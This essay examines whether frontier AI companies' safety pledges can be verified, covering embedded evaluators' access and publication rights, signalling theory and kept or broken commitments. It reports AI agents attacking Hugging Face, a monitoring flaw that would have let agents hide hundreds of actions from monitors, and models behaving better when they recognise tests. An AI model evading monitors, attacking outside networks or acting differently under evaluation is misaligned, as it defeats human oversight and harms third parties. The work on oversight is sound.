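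An incident channel lets one government warn the other, for example if a swarm of agents escapes and starts to attack foreign networks, but neither government can use it to check whether the other has reported everything. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the two governments also use their dialogue to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity for verification together. Both steps would make inspection more feasible later without committing anyone to it now.

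Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted by Alberto. Amodei's first two steps do leave China out, and his export controls are meant to hold it back. The third step would include China, but Chinese readers had reason to doubt an offer of cooperation from someone who wanted to widen America's lead over China first.

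### Foreign inspectors on company premises

No frontier AI company is known to have accepted foreign or international inspectors on its premises. The table compares how much access each proposal would have allowed.

| Proposal | What it would do | Place of foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 | Create an international authority over the most capable projects | Central: the authority could inspect any system above the threshold |
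| Altman in New Delhi, 2026 | Coordinate and respond quickly | Not mentioned |
| Altman's forum, 2026 | Set standards, analyse risks and reward those who comply | Unspecified |
| Amodei's coalition, June 2026 | Share chips among democracies and align their safety rules | Only if the country being inspected agrees |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Develop tools to pace automated AI research | Left open |
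| Amodei's third step, September 2026 | Agree limits with authoritarian states, starting with narrow ones | Hard to avoid for a speed limit |

Some foreign bodies have a degree of access to models. But UK AISI needs the companies' consent for its access, and legislators, not the companies, gave the European Commission its power to demand access. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September would work by invitation and without any international mandate.

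## What can outside evaluators now see and publish inside the companies?

Evaluators who work by invitation see only what the company agrees to show them. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to do so whether or not the others followed. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei considered this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

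Both companies published terms that autumn. Anthropic's terms come fairly close to meeting the promise, at least for one group of evaluators, but OpenAI's so far fall well short.

### What evaluators could see before

The best-known outside evaluator is the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal trials before release and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

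By 2026 METR could see much more. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. But the companies kept considerable control over what METR published. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

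OpenAI tried something closer to embedding that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood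 had not verified this.

The pilot is good evidence that inside access is useful, since a tester with only the public product would have had little chance of finding these flaws. A METR employee had found similar flaws at Anthropic in March, after testing its monitoring and security systems for three weeks.

While the pilot was under way, OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, initially for two days. They spent six days on site over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. There was so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them, but said that worry about deterring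 developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An inspector with a right of entry would have much less reason to worry about this.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the same incident to argue for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested the version of a model that a company is about to release, but the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and many risks depend on how a company supervises its models. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its point about timing is still hard to dispute, because testing a model after training is too late to catch an accident that happens during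 training.

### What the White House Accord added

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) had not matched Amodei's promise, but they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. In it, they accepted internal controls and joined Anthropic and OpenAI in pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

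The one-page accord set a much lower standard than Amodei had. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that it did not specify how auditors should conduct their reviews. A signatory could hire a consultancy to read documents for a few weeks and then claim to have complied. The accord is a voluntary pledge, and NPR took it as a signal that the government would not regulate for now.

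### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI called for "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible, at least with some evaluators.

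Neither company denied the report outright. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

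The companies had legitimate reason to fear leaks, as with any audit, and a leak could be especially damaging to companies that may soon go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. METR's own security record isn't perfect. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believed they got nothing sensitive.

However, the information a company wants to protect can also show how dangerous its model is. For example, a new training method may be both a trade secret and the reason a model has started to deceive its supervisors. If the company can remove anything confidential from a report, it can remove that explanation and leave only the reassuring parts.

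The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Employees might speak less freely with a colleague listening. If the ban applied to whole organisations, it would leave each company with fewer qualified evaluators to choose from, and would make it harder to compare companies' practices.

Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. On 14 October, METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

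### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic published its terms the next day. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that it could not make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It would therefore show this information to evaluators, who could report their evidence and conclusions.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly challenge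 those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

METR has the highest of three levels of access:

- Evaluators with limited access carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which Anthropic asked to review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August risk report, is at this level.
- Evaluators with intermediate access see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
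- Evaluators with employee-like access have similar publication rights and work inside the company. In October METR was the only one.

Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits even to METR. UA.News reported that Anthropic may remove the same three categories from publications. Both reports may be true, since METR's staff could come across such material by accident.

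Each exclusion has an ordinary justification and a drawback. Customers expect privacy, but protecting it may leave METR relying on Anthropic's own account of how people misuse Claude. Companies need confidential legal advice, but a company could hide an awkward discussion by involving its lawyers. A model's architecture (the design of its network) is valuable to competitors and irrelevant to many safety questions, but it could matter if a new design made the model's reasoning harder to read, because evaluators often look for signs of deception in that reasoning.

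On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. The November review covered the risks from automating AI research. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) is probably referring to this review when it describes a report that raised concern about how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so these two reviews don't yet show what six resident evaluators can add.

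### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" on 16 November. California sued the company that same week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of OpenAI's AI systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit gave OpenAI reason to welcome outside scrutiny, but also to be careful about what outsiders wrote down.

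OpenAI said the assessors would see some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needed. The details vary widely, and most of those in the table come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted in the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Time | Main limits |
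|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview and can withhold material, for example to protect intellectual property |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Unclear | One training run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
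| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not answer. Altman had promised to match ongoing access for people who would check whether a company keeps its commitments, but Thezvi points out that none of the four assessors has that job. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. METR wrote in its proposal that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure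 as an employee studying similar questions.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

The terms would matter if, for example, an engineer told an evaluator that staff had switched off a safety monitor for two weeks during a training run.

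At Anthropic, METR's staff could search the internal systems for records of this and ask other employees about it. If they confirmed it, they could publish it. Anthropic could remove a detail in a protected category but could not suppress the finding. The same discovery would be outside the chapter SecureBio was reviewing, and SecureBio would need Anthropic's permission to publish it.

At OpenAI, Apollo would first have to check whether the engineer was on the approved list. If the engineer was not, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the engineer could not raise the matter privately. Apollo could publish what the engineer said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

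Part of this procedure is defensible, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do unfair damage. OpenAI is also not allowed to demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend, because the company might not have approved the people with the most worrying information.

### Google, Meta and xAI

There is no public sign that Google, Meta or xAI had given evaluators employee-like access by early December. Google and Meta were not opposed to outside testing, since they had let METR test internal models in early 2026, but xAI did not take part in that exercise. All three could hire an auditor later and still keep their pledge under the accord, unless they wait so long that the pledge becomes meaningless.

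### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He welcomed the arrangement but thought the METR team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some unread. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view, since its researchers had to rely on AI agents to read material from a single incident.

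John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and said the arrangement was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. A small team can also be useful without reading everything, because staff who don't know which training run METR will examine have some reason to follow the rules on all of them. Still, six people can be much more confident about what they found than about the rest of the company.

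More evaluators would help only up to a point. Access gives them better evidence, but they still lack reliable methods for predicting how a model will behave outside the settings they test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond those settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluating systems of several interacting agents was "a mess".

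### Companies that choose their examiners

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, warned that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. An evaluator who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. METR is in a stronger position than most. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it probably doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs their cooperation, as its admission about the Hugging Face report shows.

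Accenture is a more awkward choice because of its financial ties to Anthropic. In September Anthropic named the consultancy as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators argued in an open letter, apparently the one Hinton signed, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

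Under Anthropic's October criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to pass that test, but it still has a commercial reason to please Anthropic, its partner. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for funding and access, and said it was discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs. Accenture's access and publication rights were also more limited at the start than METR's.

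### A promise that shrank

The sharpest criticism of OpenAI came from three safety researchers it had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more.

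The dismissed OpenAI employees have a grievance against the company, but they also saw the negotiations firsthand, and the published terms support their account. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. The dismissals, justified or not, may also have made OpenAI's remaining staff more cautious about what they tell assessors.

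OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is a fair defence of starting with pilots, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access before the company knew whether it could provide it. OpenAI also said its programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which are much easier to meet than Altman's pledge. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

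### Bank examiners and treaty inspectors

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The two are most alike in daily work, since METR's evaluators and bank examiners both sit among employees, read internal records and ask questions. Their power is very different, because American bank examiners work for government agencies and a bank cannot lawfully turn them away.

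Bank examiners also publish less than METR. They generally keep their reports confidential because the regulator can order a bank to fix the problems they find. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it relies on publication to pressure the company. Redactions therefore reduce METR's influence more than confidentiality reduces a bank examiner's.

Amodei now wants a law that would require companies to admit embedded evaluators. Until there is one, the arrangements compare as follows.

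| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | US bank examiners | Treaty inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Anthropic chooses the organisation | OpenAI chooses the organisations and often approves their staff | The regulator | The international agency, though a state can reject individuals |
| Do they have a right of entry? | Only by agreement with the company | Only by agreement with the company | Yes, under statute | Yes, under a treaty and national law |
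| What can they see? | Roughly what the company's risk teams see, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Selected models, data and records, and in some cases approved staff | The bank's books, records and officers | Declared sites, relevant records and, under the chemical treaty, staff |
| What can they publish? | Their findings, with redactions they can contest | Findings after redaction, with further limits for some assessors | Very little; reports are generally confidential | Usually little; reports go to governments and the agency |
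| Who can end it? | Either side, subject to their agreement | Either side, subject to their agreement; some assessments also have a fixed length | The legislature or the regulator, not the bank | A state, by leaving the treaty or expelling inspectors; not the company |

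## Are the companies' statements credible commitments or cheap talk?

OpenAI and Anthropic can both end their arrangements with outside evaluators. The credibility of their promises therefore depends largely on what each company would lose by breaking them. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the Cold War, when governments had to judge whether a rival's threats and promises were serious.

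### When words alone carry information

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because the sender faces no penalty for a false message. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth is in.

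Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger, while the company wants it to be 0.1 lower. (The figures in this section's examples are invented.) If the regulator believed any exact number the company reported, the company would understate the danger, so the regulator can't believe such reports.

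But the company can credibly say "low" or "high" if both sides understand "low" to cover everything up to 0.7. The regulator then sets the rules at the middle of the range, which is 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". A company whose model is at 0.7 wants rules of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it has no preference. A company with a model below 0.7 does better by saying "low", and one with a model above 0.7 does better by saying "high", so neither has a reason to lie. The regulator learns which side of 0.7 the model is on, but not exactly where it is. If the company wanted rules at least 0.25 lighter than the regulator does, no dividing line would remove the reason to lie, and the regulator would learn nothing from what the company says.

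MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *Cheap Talk* describes the two extremes. A sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but messages are worthless when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

Frontier companies and the public share some interests, since no company wants its model to cause a disaster. A company that calls its own product dangerous also invites stricter rules, so Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate about biological risks was somewhat informative even without published evidence. The warning also advertised how capable the models were, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight. A statement in favour of inspection is less informative, because a company with something to hide also benefits from making one.

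### What a promise has to cost

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted talk with moves, which bring a loss, carry a risk or rule out later choices. A general who burns the bridge behind his army shows that he means to stay, because he can no longer retreat. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by committing themselves in front of an audience, usually voters, that will punish them for backing down. They can also sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops.

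Two hypothetical AI firms, one careful and one careless, each value public praise for supporting inspection at 10. If inspected, the careful firm would lose 4, mostly in staff time, and the careless firm would lose 15, because it would have to fix the problems inspectors found. The careful firm accepts inspection because it gains 10 − 4 = 6, and the careless firm declines because it would end up with 10 − 15 = −5, so observers can tell the firms apart by their choices.

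Suppose instead that a firm can win the same praise by saying that inspection may be needed one day. A careless firm can say this as easily as a careful one, so both say it, and nobody can tell from the statement which is careful. A public that understood this would stop giving them credit for it.

A promise to accept inspection in three years is harder to classify. The firm is praised now and can break the promise later if it accepts a consequence such as a fine or lost customers.

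| Price of breaking the promise | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Promises, then breaks its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
| Between 4 and 10 | Promises and keeps its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
| Above 10 | Promises and keeps its word | Does not promise |

The careless firm makes the promise whenever the praise is worth more than the later penalty for breaking it. In the middle row, the public learns which firm is careless only after three years. The penalty must also be larger if broken promises might go unnoticed. If the public would discover only one in four, the penalty must exceed 40 to deter the careless firm.

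Economists also study the opposite of cheap talk, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify what is said. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two cases as ends of a continuum. An AI company's voluntary pledges fall between them, since a false statement could embarrass the company but outsiders can rarely check it. Inspection would bring the pledges closer to the verifiable case.

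### How companies scored on their pledges

Starting in July 2023, companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no items and scores all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

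| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The published average is 53.3 percent, although the individual scores average closer to 52.5. xAI is missing because it did not sign.

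The companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. They averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. They averaged only 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17 percent on protecting model files from theft. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9 percent for protecting model files, but that can't be right, because 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds.) The item closest to inspection was sharing non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, because of their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

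These scores measure disclosure more than conduct, so OpenAI's 83 percent is not the share of its promises that it kept. A company may protect its model files well but say nothing about it for fear of helping thieves. Companies also got credit for a constructive step even if they were doing something else that worked against the promise. The study cannot show what companies would have done without the pledges.

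At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised, among other things, to publish a framework for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted 20 signatories and found that eight, including all three from China, had not published one. This is a poor result for a promise that should have been among the easiest to keep, since publishing a framework takes little effort and anyone can check whether a company has done it.

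In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that did appear against 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for doing so. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural for such a young field. Their more serious criticism was that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept its commitments. Vague wording also makes it easier for a company to break a promise, because it can deny having done so.

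### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

Six weeks after its founders proposed an international authority, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The promise was about research, not inspection, but it is a good test of how OpenAI treats a specific public commitment.

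Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent and OpenAI's leaders had routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. The six were anonymous, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

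OpenAI did not comment to Fortune, but it answered five senators who wrote to Altman that summer. They had asked what steps it was taking to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the real percentage was. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Jason Kwon replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise, which he described as 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI's position was that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and Altman said the same in an X post that NDTV reproduced.

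OpenAI was partly right, because the 2023 announcement expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement dedicated the computing power to superintelligence alignment, and it described OpenAI's work on the safety of products like ChatGPT as separate. Under the broader reading, OpenAI could count work it was already doing toward the commitment.

The 20 percent promise also committed OpenAI to less than it seemed to. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The words "secured to date" also fixed the amount in July 2023, when OpenAI had far less computing power than it would have later. Suppose it had secured 100 units by then and went on to use 1,500 over the four years. It could have kept its promise, read literally, with 20 units, or 1.3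 percent of what it used. In his 2024 post, Altman left out "secured to date" and promised at least 20 percent of "the computing resources", which would be 300 units in this example.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has not missed the deadline. There is strong evidence that it denied the team the computing power people expected. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has met its own broader version of the commitment, because it has not published the figures.

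The people best placed to say whether OpenAI was keeping its promises had reason to keep quiet. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI later told the senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements. Still, a public promise constrains a company only if the public can learn that the company broke it, and those agreements made that less likely.

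### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It kept a similar commitment when it rewrote the policy in 2024.

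The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards for the most dangerous models are now mostly in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It would still delay a highly capable model in two situations:

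- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

Anthropic judges whether either situation exists. Neither commitment applies in the situation that seems most likely, a close race with at least one careless competitor.

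In a post explaining the change, the company said tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had come out. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might not be able to achieve the security needed at the highest levels. Above all, it argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

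The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Since then, it had become less hopeful that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time the more demanding levels arrived. Its uncertainty about tests is a weaker reason, because a company can promise to pause when it is unsure, and Anthropic said it had applied safeguards early in such cases.

Anthropic introduced the safeguards for its third level in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. It then rewrote the policy before reaching levels at which the cost might have been very high, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It therefore kept the affordable part of its promise, but nobody will now find out whether it would have kept the expensive part. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that he thought the company was basically giving up on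 hard commitments, but that breaking them officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. That is fair, because outsiders could at least read the new terms and adjust.

Other parts of the new policy are easier to check than the old promise. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and about once a year it must commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The policy requires external review of a risk report only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic considers highly capable, though METR has been reviewing the reports anyway.

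Anthropic's board can still change all of this. It must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help hold the company accountable, but Anthropic may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. It had released three more versions by 26 May. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for California's SB 53, a practice thezvi criticised as one submission for the law and another "for real". California can presumably enforce only the SB 53 framework.

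### Acts that cost something

Some of the companies' actions in 2026 were expensive. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The next month OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April, and Mynavi News reported in November that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

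Delays like these are better evidence of concern about safety than another essay. They are weaker evidence that a company would accept inspection, because it can stop training without letting anyone look at its records. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act as it did. Investors might have paid less for a company whose agents had just attacked another firm, and customers might have left if it had changed nothing.

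Two of Anthropic's acts served oversight more directly. Its $20 million donation to Public First Action was a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, though the group did not campaign for international inspectors. Anthropic also admitted METR without being legally required to, and so took on part of the burden of an inspection. Of the acts on record, this is the closest to the careful firm's choice in the example.

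A company may recover part of that loss through hiring. Amodei wrote in his November essay that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in the practice. If he is right, real companies can get something like the praise in the example, and they benefit from deserving it. Thezvi pointed out that candidates may cite such practices just because they want the job.

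### The incumbent's reward

LeCun offered a more suspicious explanation in 2023, regulatory capture. Suppose a law requiring inspection would keep a new competitor out of the market, and this is worth 8 to each firm in the example. The careful firm now gains 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 from the law. The careless firm gains 10 + 8 − 15 = 3, so it also supports the law, and the public can no longer use that support to tell the two firms apart.

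Endorsements of laws that bind everyone are therefore harder to interpret than they look. This applies to the audit duty in Illinois, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, and to the licences Microsoft proposed in 2023. In its new Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but it gives up little by writing that in a footnote.

The wish for an advantage over competitors doesn't fully explain the companies' behaviour, though. If heavy duties were that profitable for incumbents, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed SB 1047, but they fought or criticised it. That motive also doesn't explain why Anthropic admitted METR before any law required competitors to do anything similar. Companies can also want both safety and a commercial advantage. A rule may serve both aims, in which case their support for it is weak evidence of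 sincerity but no evidence against the rule.

### Raising the price of a broken promise

A company can make its promises more credible by creating consequences for breaking them. The simplest way is to sign a contract. A company could agree to give UK AISI access to every major new model for 30 days before release, to give a year's notice before ending the arrangement, and to let the institute announce any refusal to provide a model. The last term would put pressure on the company even if the institute was reluctant to sue.

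The company could also pay a deposit and get it back for each model it provides on time. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek calls costs of roughly this kind reducible, because the signaller can recover some of what it paid. In his experiments, reducible costs could make a signal more credible even when they were low, whereas the other types of cost he tested worked when they were high.

A general promise to the public is harder to enforce. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's shift from its original form (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Other courts could rule differently, but most people who rely on a company's safety pledges are in a much weaker position than Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and could afford years of litigation.

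A contract also needs terms that someone can check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a reviewer might deal with a vague framework. After listing its commitments, the reviewer could grade each one, but the grades would be very open to interpretation. Alternatively, the company or a professional services firm could turn the commitments into specific controls. For example, "We test for hacking ability before release" might become a rule that a named manager must sign the test results before customers can use the model. Staff would find such a rule easier to follow, and a reviewer could look for the signature.

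Duties concerning a company's board can work if they are specific and somebody outside the company can enforce them. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general in October 2025 as part of the deal allowing it to restructure. The memorandum gave OpenAI's non-profit foundation a year to add a director who didn't also sit on the board of the for-profit company. OpenAI announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, called this the bare minimum because only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. But OpenAI met the duty on time, and anyone could see that it had. The duty was also a much smaller commitment than a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, so the comparison shows only that clear terms and an outside enforcer can help.

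Boards could use the same method for oversight. Anthropic's board could adopt a rule that any weakening of the Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect a year after publication, unless the trust agrees to a shorter period. Evaluators, employees and legislators would then have time to object. The board could repeal the rule, but it would have to do so publicly, and this would do some damage to its reputation.

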